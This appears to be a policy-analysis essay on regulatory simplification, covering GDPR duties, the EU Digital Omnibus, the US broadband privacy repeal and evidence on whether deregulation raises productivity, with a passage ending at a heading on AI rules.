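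When the European Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, it forecast that firms would save about €2.3 billion a year. Removing the notification duty accounted for only €130 million of this. The Commission expected most of the rest to come from replacing each country's law with one regulation, so that firms active in several countries would need less legal advice. In its own 2012 assessment, the British Ministry of Justice forecast a net cost to the UK of £100 million to £360 million a year, because it expected the new duties to cost far more than the Commission did.

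No later evaluation appears to have measured either saving. In the UK, firms no longer had to describe their data processing to the regulator but still had to pay it a yearly fee. The lowest fee rose from £35 to £40, so small firms had less paperwork but paid slightly more.

There is no evidence that ending notification harmed anyone, but the effect would be nearly impossible to isolate because the GDPR introduced fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover and a duty to report data breaches on the same day. It also replaced the notice to the authority with a register that each organisation keeps and shows to the authority on request. Journalists and researchers lost out because they cannot consult an internal register. The case therefore supports replacing a weak duty with stronger ones, but offers little evidence about dropping a duty without a replacement.

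### Bank privacy notices

Since 1999 American banks have had to explain to customers how they share personal information, and they used to send a privacy notice every year even if nothing had changed. In 2014 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau let many banks post the notice online instead of mailing it, and estimated that this would save the industry about $17 million a year.

In December 2015 Congress went further and ended the annual notice requirement for banks that meet two conditions. The bank must not share information in ways that customers have a legal right to refuse, and it must not have changed its policy since the last notice. New customers still receive a notice when they open an account. A bank that sells customer details to outside marketers must still send the notice every year.

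This exemption is close to pure simplification because it covers only notices that contained no new information and offered customers no choices. Nobody appears to have found that it reduced protection, but nobody seems to have studied the question closely.

The notices could also be used to check compliance across the industry, which Congress probably did not consider. Cranor, Leon and Ur (2016) collected the standard notices that 6,191 financial institutions had posted online and compared them by computer. They found institutions that apparently did not let customers limit sharing when the law required it, and others whose notices contradicted themselves. Few customers would have noticed either problem, but a regulator with the same software could have. The 2014 rule let banks stop mailing their notices if they posted them online. The 2015 exemption has no such condition, so it weakened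 this inexpensive check, even though keeping the online copy would have cost banks very little.

### The broadband privacy rules

An internet provider carries all of a household's traffic. Encryption hides the content of most web pages, but the provider can often still see which sites a customer visits and when. In October 2016 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, adopted rules that would require providers to get a customer's express consent before using or sharing sensitive data, including browsing history, app use and precise location. Providers could use or share less sensitive data unless the customer objected.

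Congress cancelled the FCC's broadband privacy rules under the Congressional Review Act. The Senate voted 50–48 and the House 215–205, and President Trump signed the resolution on April 3, 2017. The consent requirements were not due to apply until December 2017 at the earliest, so they never took effect.

Supporters of the repeal argued that the rules treated providers unfairly, because Google and Facebook could use browsing data under the looser standards of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. But the repeal did not immediately put providers under the FTC, because the law bars the agency from regulating common carriers and the FCC had classified broadband as a common carrier service in 2015. The FTC regained its authority only in June 2018, after the FCC reversed that decision. Until then, providers were mainly subject to an older telecoms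 privacy statute.

The act still bars the FCC from reissuing a similar rule. But in August 2025 a federal appeals court read that ban narrowly and let the FCC keep a data breach reporting requirement that resembled one part of the cancelled package.

In 2019 the FTC ordered six large internet providers, including AT&T, Verizon and Comcast, to explain their data practices. Its staff published the findings in October 2021 as *A Look at What ISPs Know About You*.

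- Several providers combined data from different products, and some combined browsing and app data with personal details to target advertising.
- Some sorted customers into sensitive groups, for example by race or sexual orientation.
- Some shared customers' real-time location with other companies.
- Several promised not to sell personal data but let others use it or profit from it in ways that they disclosed only in the fine print.
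- Many offered privacy choices that were hard to find or that nudged customers towards sharing more.

The staff report shows what providers did after the repeal, and that the repeal mattered, because the 2016 rules would have required express consent for the use of browsing and app data. It does not show that the repeal caused these practices, because it has no comparable data from before 2017 and no group of providers still bound by the rules to compare against. Some of the practices also predated the repeal. Verizon began adding an identifier to customers' mobile traffic in 2012 that they could not delete, and the FCC penalised it in March 2016.

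The rules also would not have stopped everything on the list. They required consent, and some customers would have given it, especially if a provider designed the request to encourage them. They did not cover data that a provider's advertising business collected from other companies' websites. Weak enforcement explains the sale of location data better than the repeal does, because the older statute already restricted it. The FCC used that statute in 2024 to fine the largest mobile carriers nearly $200 million, and the carriers contested the fines in court.

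Maine may offer a better test, because its own law required providers to obtain express consent from July 2020. A researcher could compare customers there with customers of the same companies in neighbouring states, but no such study seems to exist. Without one, the size of the harm from the repeal is unknown.

### The record-keeping exemption

The internal register that replaced notification lists each way an organisation uses personal data, with the purpose, the people concerned, anyone who receives the data and, where possible, how long the organisation keeps it. AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the register as an overview of all of a company's data processing.

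The GDPR already exempts organisations with fewer than 250 staff from keeping a register of their data processing. The exemption does not cover processing that is likely to pose a risk to people, involves sensitive data such as health records, or is more than occasional. Nearly every employer runs a monthly payroll, and so must still keep at least a partial register.

In May 2025 the Commission proposed to fix this in its fourth omnibus. Organisations with fewer than 750 staff would need a register only for "high risk" processing, according to the Commission's description on Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law. The law firm A&O Shearman explains that the stated aim was to avoid a "cliff-edge" of new duties when a firm outgrows the small-business category. A Council of the EU document shows that some governments asked for a limit of 1,000 staff.

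The higher figure prevailed in the deal that negotiators reached in June 2026 and Parliament approved in November. The relief for growing firms applies to companies with fewer than 1,000 employees and up to €200 million in turnover or €172 million in total assets. Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD : le registre allégé pour les entreprises* (2026) reports that the register exemption extends to firms of up to 1,000 staff, with exceptions. The Council must still formally adopt the new rules, according to the European Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026).

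Dropping the "occasional" condition matters more than raising the threshold from 250 to 1,000 employees, although the higher threshold attracted most of the attention. Without the condition, smaller firms, which are nearly all of the EU's companies, gain a real exemption for the first time. První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii* (2026) reports that the Commission estimated its original, narrower category of mid-sized firms at almost 38,000 companies.

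The saving per firm is probably modest. A hypothetical manufacturer with 600 staff might spend half an hour a year updating each of the 50 entries in its register, at €40 an hour. It would save €1,000 a year, and 38,000 such firms would save €38 million. The Commission's estimate of €380 million a year also covers the package's other reliefs. Firms will still need much of the same information, because they must tell people how they use personal data and answer requests for copies of it.

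Staff numbers are a poor guide to how risky a firm's use of data is. Clearview AI built a face-recognition database of billions of photographs with a few dozen employees. The exemption does not cover high-risk processing, but each firm has to decide for itself whether its processing is high risk, and the register is one of the main tools for deciding. A careless firm may therefore skip the register because it has not noticed that its processing is high risk.

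Three parliamentary committees proposed a further safeguard in the European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards the extension of certain mitigating measures*. The safeguard would have required firms to record processing that is a core part of their business, which would have covered most companies that trade in data. Paulic's account of the June deal, *New wave of EU simplifications for small mid-cap companies approved*, mentions only the high-risk condition.

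Regulators objected mainly to the drafting. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion in July 2025. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, they asked why the proposal counted staff instead of using the new company categories, and wanted the text to state that exempt firms need records only for their high-risk activities. AK Europa was more critical and warned that extending small-firm privileges to larger companies could disadvantage the smallest businesses.

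The UK's version of the GDPR still has the old 250-staff exemption, so UK firms could serve as a comparison group. Researchers could track complaints and data breaches at firms with 250 to 999 staff in the UK and the EU. They would have to plan this before the EU change takes effect, because exempt firms that keep no register may be less able to say which data they have lost.

### The data part of the Digital Omnibus

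The Commission proposed a much larger change on November 19, 2025. The data part of its Digital Omnibus, COM(2025) 837, would amend the GDPR, the rules on cookies and several other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission forecast cumulative savings of €5 billion by 2029 from the whole package, including its separate AI part.

The most contested proposal concerned the definition of personal data. If a hospital replaces patients' names with code numbers, keeps the key and sends the records to a software company, the hospital still holds personal data because it can identify the patients. Under the Commission's proposal, the records would not be personal data for the software company if the company had no realistic means of identifying anyone. The Commission presented this as writing into law a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that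 coded data are not necessarily personal data for every recipient.

The definition of personal data decides whether the GDPR applies at all. If data fall outside it, the holder has no duty under the GDPR to keep them secure, delete them or answer questions about them. Online advertisers identify people by code numbers instead of names, so a narrower definition could exempt much of their work from the law. This would save firms far more than dropping the register, but the savings would come from ending protection. This part of the proposal was deregulation, and the EDPB and EDPS opposed it. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

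The member states agreed their position on October 21, 2026, and rejected the new definition.

| Subject | Existing law | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Information about anyone whom the holder or another party could reasonably identify | Not personal for a holder who cannot identify the person | Keeps the definition; adds standards for coded data |
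| Cookies | Consent, unless the service strictly needs them | Fewer requests for consent; browsers could send users' choices automatically | No consent needed for providing a service, measuring audiences or device security |
| Sensitive data | Banned, with listed exceptions | New exceptions for AI training and biometric checks | Allows both, with added safeguards |
| Reports of cyber incidents | Separate reports under several laws | One EU portal | National portals |

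The single portal for incident reports was one of the clearest simplifications in the package. A hacked company would have filed one report instead of several, and the authorities would have received the same information. Governments preferred national portals, so a company working in several countries may still have to use more than one. Governments had also accepted only a reduced version of the VAT one-stop shop.

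Helen McEntee, Ireland's foreign affairs and trade minister, said the agreement would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Neither business nor privacy groups were satisfied. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise called it a step in entirely the wrong direction (*Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*), and the privacy group noyb wrote that governments had created "massive loopholes for AI" (*AI*). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) likewise judged that the Council had often made data easier to use at the expense of privacy.

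Some lawyers doubt that the AI provisions would make compliance easier. White cites Lokke Moerel of the law firm Morrison & Foerster, who argues that the Commission's original text on AI training would create more problems than it solved. Berjon, a technology policy specialist, finds in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026) that a few provisions simplify the rules, but a larger number would work against the Commission's own aims.

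The Commission again proposed the changes without a full impact assessment. According to Turki (2026), in *Datenmissbrauch am Arbeitsplatz könnte bald schwerer aufzudecken sein*, the European Trade Union Institute tried to fill part of this gap with a study, which concluded that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used their right to a copy of their data to defend their rights at work. The Commission wanted to let firms refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection. This would spare employers some costly and tactical requests, but it would make it harder for workers to find out how software sets their pay or why it has dismissed them.

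Cookie banners offer the best chance of saving money without reducing protection, because they are costly and protect people badly. *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that many banners break EU law or trick users into agreeing, and that people tire of answering them. It suggests that users could instead set their preference once in the browser, which would send it to every site.

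Earlier attempts to let browsers communicate users' privacy choices failed. Websites found a system from the early 2000s too complicated, and advertisers largely ignored a simpler "Do Not Track" signal from 2009 because no law required them to obey it. California has required companies to respect a newer signal, Global Privacy Control, since 2021. Zimmeck and Berjon, a co-author of the paper, helped write that standard and so have an interest in its success. Still, the history supports their point that a signal needs legal force. The Commission's draft would have given such signals that force in the EU.

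The package is still far from becoming law. Parliament must agree a position before it can negotiate with the Council, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reports that the parliamentary talks were on hold in early December 2026 because of a split within the largest group, the centre-right European People's Party. Nordic business organisations used the pause to propose seven amendments that they said would strengthen the simplification.

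### What the GDPR cost firms

Supporters of loosening the GDPR can point to good evidence that it harmed the app market. *Rules Without End*, from the free-market think tank ECIPE, cites a 50% drop in the number of new apps. The figure matches *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR began to apply, and the number of new ones fell by half. Using a model of the app market, the study estimated that people's use of apps would eventually be about a third lower than without the regulation.

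Google's store serves the whole world, so the study had no clearly unaffected group of apps for comparison. Some of the fall may reflect other changes at the time, including Google's removal of low-quality apps. Many of the lost apps had few users, although a few of the apps that developers never launched might have become popular.

In a working paper, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) used a difference-in-differences design to compare investment deals in young technology firms in the EU and the US before and after May 2018. The number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the US, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. The study covers only the first few months, when US investment was booming. If investors also moved money from European firms to American ones, the comparison counts that money twice, as a European loss and an American gain.

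The most direct evidence on data use comes from Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), who had seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company. After the GDPR, European firms reduced their data storage by 26% and their processing by 15% relative to similar American firms. They calculated that the regulation had the same effect as a 20% rise in the price of data. Because the records cover only one cloud company, they may miss data that firms moved elsewhere.

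Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) looked at profits in 61 countries and 34 industries. They compared companies by how much their industry sold to the EU, reasoning that the GDPR should affect companies with many European customers more. Exposed companies' profits fell by about 8% and their sales by about 2%. Small technology companies lost nearly twice as much profit as the average, while the largest ones were barely affected. Industries that sell heavily to Europe may differ in other ways, such as how much the 2018 trade disputes hurt them.

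These studies reach similar conclusions from different data, so the GDPR very probably imposed real costs, especially on small technology firms. None of them estimates the value of privacy. Firms that store less data expose less in a breach, and one aim of the GDPR was to make them collect only what they need. Part of the 26% fall therefore reflects better data protection, although the study cannot show how much.

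### How much of the cost could return

Repealing part of a law does not necessarily reverse the losses firms suffered when it took effect. Much of the cost was one-off, and companies cannot recover what they have already spent on mapping their data, rewriting contracts and redesigning software. A looser rule also cannot bring back an app whose developer gave up in 2018.

The studies also measure the effect of the whole regulation, including its fines and the uncertainty of the first months, whereas the omnibuses change only some duties. Suppose the register accounts for 5% of a firm's yearly compliance cost, and the firm would still need to do half of that work for other purposes. Abolishing the register would then save 2.5% of the compliance cost, which would have no visible effect on profits or venture investment.

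Some of the cost of data protection law to firms comes from people's choices, such as refusing to be tracked, and a government can remove that cost only by overriding those choices. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) studied a company that tracks visitors to travel websites. After the GDPR gave people a way to opt out, the company observed 12.5% fewer consumers. Those who remained were easier to follow and worth more to advertisers, which made up part of the loss.

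Other costs had faded before anyone changed the law. In a study of more than 27,000 websites, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers just after the GDPR began to apply, but that the number had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018. The websites may have found cheaper ways to comply or stopped worrying about enforcement. Either way, loosening the rules now would save them less than the initial drop suggests.

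Narrower duties could save firms the recurring part of the cost. If the GDPR does act like a 20% tax on data, reducing that burden enough would probably lead firms to store and use more data. This is the strongest economic argument for narrowing the definition of personal data, but the gain depends on reducing protection. Many firms would still keep their present systems, because their customers in California or Brazil have similar rights and contracts with large clients often require privacy records.

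Changing the law also burdens firms, which must pay lawyers to explain the new text and may wait years for courts to settle what it means. A European start-up choosing how to store its customers' data in late 2026 does not know which definition of personal data will apply when its product reaches the market.

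## Whether lighter rules made firms more competitive

Looser data rules could return some of what the GDPR cost firms without benefiting the wider economy. Governments still present simplification as a way to make their countries more competitive, but they seldom explain how to tell whether it has worked.

### What competitiveness means

A firm is competitive if it can sell at a profit against its rivals. The term is vaguer when applied to a country, so economists break it down into things they can measure. Sponsors of simplification packages have claimed to improve everything listed in the table below.

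| Measure | Meaning | Example of a claim | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Output from a given amount of labour and capital | The EU's 2007 programme would raise GDP by 1.4% | Apparently never tested |
| Investment | Spending on buildings, equipment, software and research | The environment omnibus would speed up approval of projects worth €30 billion a year | Not yet law |
| Market entry | New firms, products or stock market listings | The JOBS Act would bring more companies to the stock market | About 21 more listings a year |
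| Export share | A country's share of world sales | The chemicals omnibus would help an industry under threat from foreign rivals | Too recent to measure |

The EU's current programme has a numerical target only for administrative costs. The Commission could meet that target in full without improving any of these measures.

### From a cheaper rule to a more productive economy

Lighter rules make a country more productive only if firms spend less on complying, use the money and staff they save for something more valuable, and do not gain at the expense of other firms in the same country. To win a larger share of exports, firms also have to gain on their foreign rivals.

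Savings often fail to reach firms. E-invoicing, the largest item in the EU's first programme, had saved about 3% of the forecast amount by 2017.

There is stronger evidence that firms invest more when a government removes a rule that stopped them from doing business than when it removes one that took up their time. Small American companies raised their investment by 19% after a reform let them issue shares more quickly. In the late 1970s, President Carter loosened controls on prices and competition in air, rail and road transport. *Deregulatory Deceptions* (Coglianese, Sarin and Shapiro, 2020) cites an estimate that this brought consumers $70 billion a year in benefits. *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* (Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto, 2016) cites research showing that investment surged in the United States and Britain after they deregulated transport and telecoms, compared with France,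 Germany and Italy. But the transport and telecoms controls had restricted competition, whereas the omnibuses mostly reduce reporting, cover fewer firms or postpone duties.

Lighter rules can also help some firms at the expense of others. When stress tests made large American banks cut back on risky small-business loans, smaller banks took over some of the lending and the total did not fall. Relaxing the tests could therefore return lending to the large banks without increasing the total.

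Whether a lighter rule helps firms compete with foreign rivals depends on who has to follow the rule. The EU's cosmetics rules also apply to imports, so loosening them helps importers too. Limits on factory emissions apply only to factories in the EU, so loosening them can help local producers compete with imports, but it also exposes the factories' neighbours to more pollution.

Even if all these steps work, the direct effect is small. Meeting the Commission's current target in full would save a little over 0.2% of EU output, which is too small a change to detect in the national accounts when spread over several years.

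### The 1.4% forecast

The forecast for the 2007 programme was about six times larger. The European Commission's *Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2007) based it on a 2006 study by Gelauff and Lejour, published by the CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau. They used a computer model of how prices, wages and production adjust to one another, and assumed that paperwork costs were mainly wages, so that cutting paperwork would make labour more productive. On that assumption, a 25% cut would eventually raise GDP by up to 1.4%. The Commission got a similar result from the same model with slightly different assumptions, and up to 1.8% from another model.

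These models assumed that firms would save the time and use it well, so they could not test either. The forecast also seems to have been based on a larger cut than the EU made. CPB studies estimated administrative burdens at from 1.5% of GDP in Britain and Sweden to 6.8% in countries such as Greece and Hungary. When the European Commission repeated the forecast in 2012, it equated 1.4% of GDP with €150 billion. By that measure, the €123.8 billion of paperwork covered by the programme was about 1.2% of GDP, less than the lowest national figure. The €30.8 billion in adopted savings was about 0.3% of GDP, a fifth of the forecast gain. The forecast could still have been right if governments had also cut purely national paperwork by a quarter. All of them set similar targets, but the Commission said "the next few years" would show whether they had met them.

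No evaluation of the forecast seems to exist. Comparing output before and after the programme would not show its effect, because the financial crisis struck in the middle of it. The EU economy was smaller in 2012 than in 2008, but it might have been smaller still without the programme.

The British government similarly claimed that its own 25% target could add 0.9% to GDP. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Thirty-Second Report* (2008) noted that there was no conclusive evidence linking regulation to productivity, and warned that the claimed savings should be treated with caution because the baseline was approximate. Governments in 35 jurisdictions still report difficulties with measurement, according to the OECD's *Smart Regulations, Strong Business*.

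The closest thing to a test is *Administrative Simplification and Economic Growth*, which covers six kinds of business regulation in 182 countries and compares each country with itself over time. Cutting burdens in certain areas was associated with faster growth. This supports the general idea behind the EU's target, but not the 1.4% figure. The method removes permanent differences between countries, but governments that cut paperwork often cut taxes or open up trade in the same years, which could also explain some of the growth.

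### Does the volume of regulation slow growth?

Some economists have looked for the effect of all regulation at once. Dawson and Seater (2013), in *Federal regulation and aggregate economic growth*, measured American regulation by the number of pages in the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains every federal rule in force. The code grew from 19,335 pages in 1949 to 134,261 in 2005. They estimated that the added rules had reduced annual economic growth by about two percentage points on average.

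A loss of two percentage points of growth a year, compounded over 56 years, would mean that the American economy could have been about three times as large in 2005 if the rules had stayed as they were in 1949. That is hard to believe, since no large country has ever come close to that level of income, however lightly it regulated. The estimate is also unstable. The same two economists put the loss at about one point a year for the same period in a 2008 draft, *Federal Regulation and Aggregate Economic Growth*.

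Dawson (2020), in *Regulation and Productivity Growth*, added eleven years of data and examined total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. The estimated effect of regulation on productivity growth roughly halved, from about two percentage points a year to one. Dawson acknowledges a risk of over-fitting, where a model has so many adjustable parts that it matches chance movements in the data. The updated model is more trustworthy because it has 15 such parts for 68 years of data, while the original productivity model had 23 for 57 years.

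Productivity growth slowed in the 1970s, when the number of pages was rising quickly, and Dawson links the two. But it slowed in most rich countries at about that time, as oil prices rose sharply. It slowed again in the 2000s, when the page count was growing slowly by historical standards. Dawson suggests that old rules may slow productivity growth more as they accumulate. This is possible, but if fast and slow growth in regulation can both explain weak productivity, the theory is difficult to refute.

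A 2020 journal article by Coffey and colleagues has a stronger design because it compares 22 industries from 1977 to 2012. They used the RegData database, which counts the terms "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required" in federal rules and estimates which industries each passage affects. They calculated that new regulation had slowed economic growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year, and that the economy would have been about 25% larger in 2012 if rules had stayed at their 1980 level. A few industries seem to have grown faster because of regulation.

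Comparing industries helps Coffey and colleagues separate the effects of regulation from events that affected the whole economy. But the comparison cannot rule out that trouble in an industry caused both slower growth and more rules, as happened in banking after 2008. They also caution that they did not weigh costs against benefits, some of which, such as cleaner air, barely appear in GDP.

*Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?* (Goldschlag and Tabarrok, 2018) used the same database and found that regulation did not explain the long decline in the creation of new American firms. *Do Federal Regulations Impede Economic Growth?* (Lorber, 2013) describes another study, which found that increasing federal regulation did not hold back growth in output or jobs. These studies leave the size of any economy-wide effect very uncertain, and none measures what happens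 when a government removes rules.

### What a word count misses

Measuring regulation by the length of its text is attractive because the text is public and goes back decades. Dawson and Seater defend the method by arguing that a longer code probably contains more rules, and more complicated ones. That is reasonable as an average over half a century but works badly for simplification packages.

- One "must" can require a label in a certain typeface or force a power station to install filters costing millions. The count treats them alike.
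- Exemptions take up space. When the Fed replaced its single threshold for large banks with four categories, it freed many banks from duties by writing more text.
- The count ignores enforcement. Dawson and Seater looked for a way to measure it, found no usable data and assumed that it did not vary with the amount of regulation. The strictness of bank supervision fell after 2018 by more than the change in the rules alone would suggest.
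- It covers only federal rules, leaving out those of the states.

A government that sets itself a target for words or rules also has a reason to remove the ones that matter least.

### British Columbia

British Columbia is the best-known example of a government that cut regulation by counting requirements. In 2001 the Canadian province's new government promised to remove a third of its regulatory requirements within three years. Officials counted each action that a law or form required people to take, and ministries had to drop two requirements for every new one. By 2004 the total had fallen by more than a third, according to *Cutting Red Tape in Canada* (2015) by Laura Jones of the Canadian Federation of Independent Business. The province then kept the total from rising again, which few governments have managed.

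British Columbia's economy had grown more slowly than most of Canada's in the 1990s and grew faster for several years after the reform. In *Regulation and Economic Growth*, Coffey and McLaughlin (2021) compared the province with the others and estimated that the reform added about one percentage point a year to its growth.

This is stronger evidence than a national page count, because it concerns an actual cut and has a comparison group. But on its first day in office the same government also cut personal income tax by about a quarter. Prices for the province's exports, such as coal and natural gas, then rose sharply, and Vancouver prepared to host the 2010 Winter Olympics. Canada has only ten provinces, so researchers cannot find another one that had the tax cut and the export boom but kept its rules. The reform may have helped, but it probably doesn't account for the full percentage point.

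### The first Trump administration's claims

President Trump and his officials claimed at various times to have removed seven, eight or 22 regulations for each new one, and credited deregulation with the strong economy before the pandemic. Coglianese and colleagues checked both claims in a report published two days before the 2020 election. They collected 1,969 actions that federal agencies completed between 2017 and 2020, excluding withdrawn plans. Only 492, a quarter, were labeled "deregulatory". Among actions with an expected effect of more than $100 million a year, 42 were deregulatory and 38 regulatory.

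The administration's ratio was higher because the administration counted deregulatory actions of any size but only significant new rules. Coglianese compared this to throwing out 22 copies of Peter Rabbit for each new War and Peace. The administration also counted delays and even proposals.

The evidence doesn't support the economic claim either. A study that Coglianese and colleagues cite found that Trump's policies as a whole made no difference to growth in output or employment. It compared the United States with a weighted mix of other economies that had followed the same path before his election. Growth had begun years before he took office, and the economy created about 1.5 million fewer jobs in his first three years than in the previous three, but this comparison is weaker evidence because growth often slows late in an expansion.

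Supporters of deregulation could answer that little of it took place, so it could not have had much effect. The federal code grew from 185,053 pages in 2016 to 185,984 in 2019. If Dawson and Seater are right that growth depends on the number of pages, the first Trump term should not have produced a boom. *On Deregulation, Trump Has Achieved Little*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also concludes that little changed. It cites one count in which the administration had won only four of 59 court cases over its actions.

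Similar doubts apply to the second term. The White House claimed savings of $211.8 billion from its 646 deregulatory actions up to October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* (2026) found only about 17 economically significant ones by March 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deregulation's year-end illusion* shows how much the total depends on a few items, including $25 billion for letting air passengers keep their shoes on at security checks and $20 billion for dropping a rule on laboratory tests that a federal court had already struck down. Shorter queues benefit travellers, but they don't make American firms more productive.

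### Regulation and the other costs of making chemicals

The European Commission hired the consultancies Technopolis and VVA to add up what EU law cost chemical companies between 2004 and 2014. Their *Cumulative Cost Assessment for the EU Chemical Industry* (2016) put the direct cost at about €9.5 billion a year, or roughly 2% of the industry's turnover and 12% of its value added (sales minus spending on materials and services). Rules on industrial emissions accounted for about a third of the cost, chemicals law such as REACH for about 30% and worker safety rules for about a quarter.

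This burden is substantial as a share of value added, which also has to cover wages, investment and profits, but as a share of turnover it is much smaller than the gap in energy prices between Europe and the United States. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, and four to five times as much for gas.

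A hypothetical American fertiliser maker has costs of $100 a tonne, half of them for gas. A European rival that pays four times as much for gas has costs of $250. If EU rules account for 2% of the European company's costs, abolishing all of them would save it $5 a tonne. Even if they account for 10%, abolishing them would save $25, and its costs would still be $125 higher than the American company's. For a maker of specialised coatings, which uses much less gas, regulation could easily matter more than energy.

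Foreign companies have safety and pollution rules of their own, so the competitive disadvantage is only the difference between their costs and the €9.5 billion assessed for EU firms. The assessment measured neither this difference nor the benefits of the rules. The Commission expected its chemicals omnibus to save €363 million a year, which is about 4% of the assessed cost and less than 0.1% of turnover. A saving that small could not noticeably change the industry's share of world sales.

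### Draghi and the critics who want more

Draghi's report gave the omnibuses much of their political support. It described how the EU economy had fallen behind the American one. As the Spanish research foundation Funcas (2025) recounts, the gap in GDP doubled from 15% to 30% after 2002, and only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies are European. Draghi attributed most of this to weak productivity, above all in technology. He thought rules contributed because they pile up and differ between member states, which makes it hard for a start-up to grow across the EU. He also noted that the EU had passed about 13,000 acts between 2019 and 2024, compared with about 5,500 federal laws and resolutions in the United States.

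The 13,000 is another raw count, and the comparison is uneven because the EU total includes routine Commission decisions, while the American one leaves out federal agency rules, of which there were about 3,200 a year between 2017 and 2019. Much of the gap in GDP also opened before the GDPR and the other recent digital laws applied, so those laws cannot have caused that part of it.

Draghi's argument about fragmentation is more convincing. Borowiecki, Giovannelli and Stráský, writing for the OECD, also attribute the EU's weak productivity to barriers between national markets, along with rigid labour markets and a financial system that channels too little of Europe's savings into young, innovative firms. They recommend cutting regulatory burdens as one of several reforms. Replacing 27 national rules with a common one could cut costs without lowering protection. The Council weakened two such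 measures, the VAT one-stop shop and the single portal for reporting cyber incidents. Draghi also called for extra investment of €750 billion to €800 billion a year, about twenty times what the Commission's burden target would save.

Free-market critics agree that the omnibuses will do little for growth, but argue that this is because they don't go far enough. In *The Commission's Simplification Agenda is a Start*, Sánchez de la Cruz (2025) complains that the Commission seems to propose two new rules for each one it repeals. He cites an estimate by the Danish think tank CEPOS that pausing new regulation and reviewing existing rules could raise EU output by 1.5–2%. Orgalim, an association of technology industries, expects its members' industries to save €7.76 billion, but likewise concludes in its *Simplification Report April 2026* (2026) that the EU is still much better at adding costs than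 at removing them.

In *Red Tape, Neatly Folded* (Vallianos, 2026), experts assembled by free-market think tanks gave the environment omnibus an average score of 6.75 on a scale from 0 (complete regulation) to 10 (complete deregulation), with 5 meaning no change. They saw the package as administrative streamlining, which is what the Commission promises, and not as genuine deregulation. Environmental groups and free-market critics judge the omnibuses by opposite standards, but both doubt the Commission's claim that the packages will deliver large gains without reducing protection.

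The critics may be right that bolder changes would have a visible effect, but they have not yet shown it. Their growth estimates rely on models or, as Dawson and Seater's does, on counts of rules. Bolder changes would also make it harder to keep protection unchanged. Radaelli (2007) suggested during the EU's first programme that businesses might not see administrative burdens as the main regulatory obstacle to their competitiveness. If so, cutting paperwork was unlikely to make them much more competitive.

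### The cost of changing the rules

Officials and businesses told RegWatchEurope they worried that reopening laws reduces predictability, which they often considered more important than the simplification itself. Companies that had already invested in meeting the sustainability rules felt punished by the first omnibus for doing so.

Suppose two rival manufacturers both expect to have to report on their supply chains. One spends €400,000 on software and training, while the other waits. If lawmakers then exempt both, the company that prepared on time is €400,000 worse off than its rival, minus any value it still gets from the software. RegWatchEurope warns that sudden revisions could discourage firms from investing in timely compliance.

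Uncertainty can also hold back ordinary investment. A company might be considering a €10 million battery recycling plant that will be worth €16 million if the current recycling rules survive, but only €5 million if lawmakers weaken them. With even odds, building now brings an average profit of €0.5 million. Waiting a year for the decision, and building only if the rules survive, brings an average of €3 million, less a year's lost income. The company does better to wait if that lost income averages less than €2.5 million.

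Research suggests that companies invest less when policy is uncertain. *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) introduced an index based on the number of newspaper articles that mention the economy, policy and uncertainty together. A rise in the index as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 predicted a fall of about 6% in American investment. *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (Gulen and Ion, 2016) found that when the index doubled, companies' quarterly investment rate was about 8.7% lower than average. The effect was stronger for companies whose investments are hard to reverse.

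Like RegData, the index is a word count and has some of the same weaknesses. It rises sharply during wars, elections and financial crises, which also reduce investment for other reasons. An omnibus on labels or record-keeping creates far less uncertainty than any of those events. The figures therefore support the direction of the effect but do not give a precise estimate of its size for the EU's packages.

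CEPS's *The EU is walking a fine line between simplification and deregulation* (2025) argues that investors prefer clear and predictable rules to the lightest ones, and recommends that lawmakers limit any delay in advance and rule out rolling extensions. Clarifying a rule and then leaving it alone could reduce uncertainty over time. This would make firms more competitive, but counts of paperwork would not measure the gain. In April 2026 the Commission dropped the full revision of REACH, saying that companies needed legal certainty, though by then it had ten omnibus packages reopening other laws.

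## What the record says about delaying AI rules

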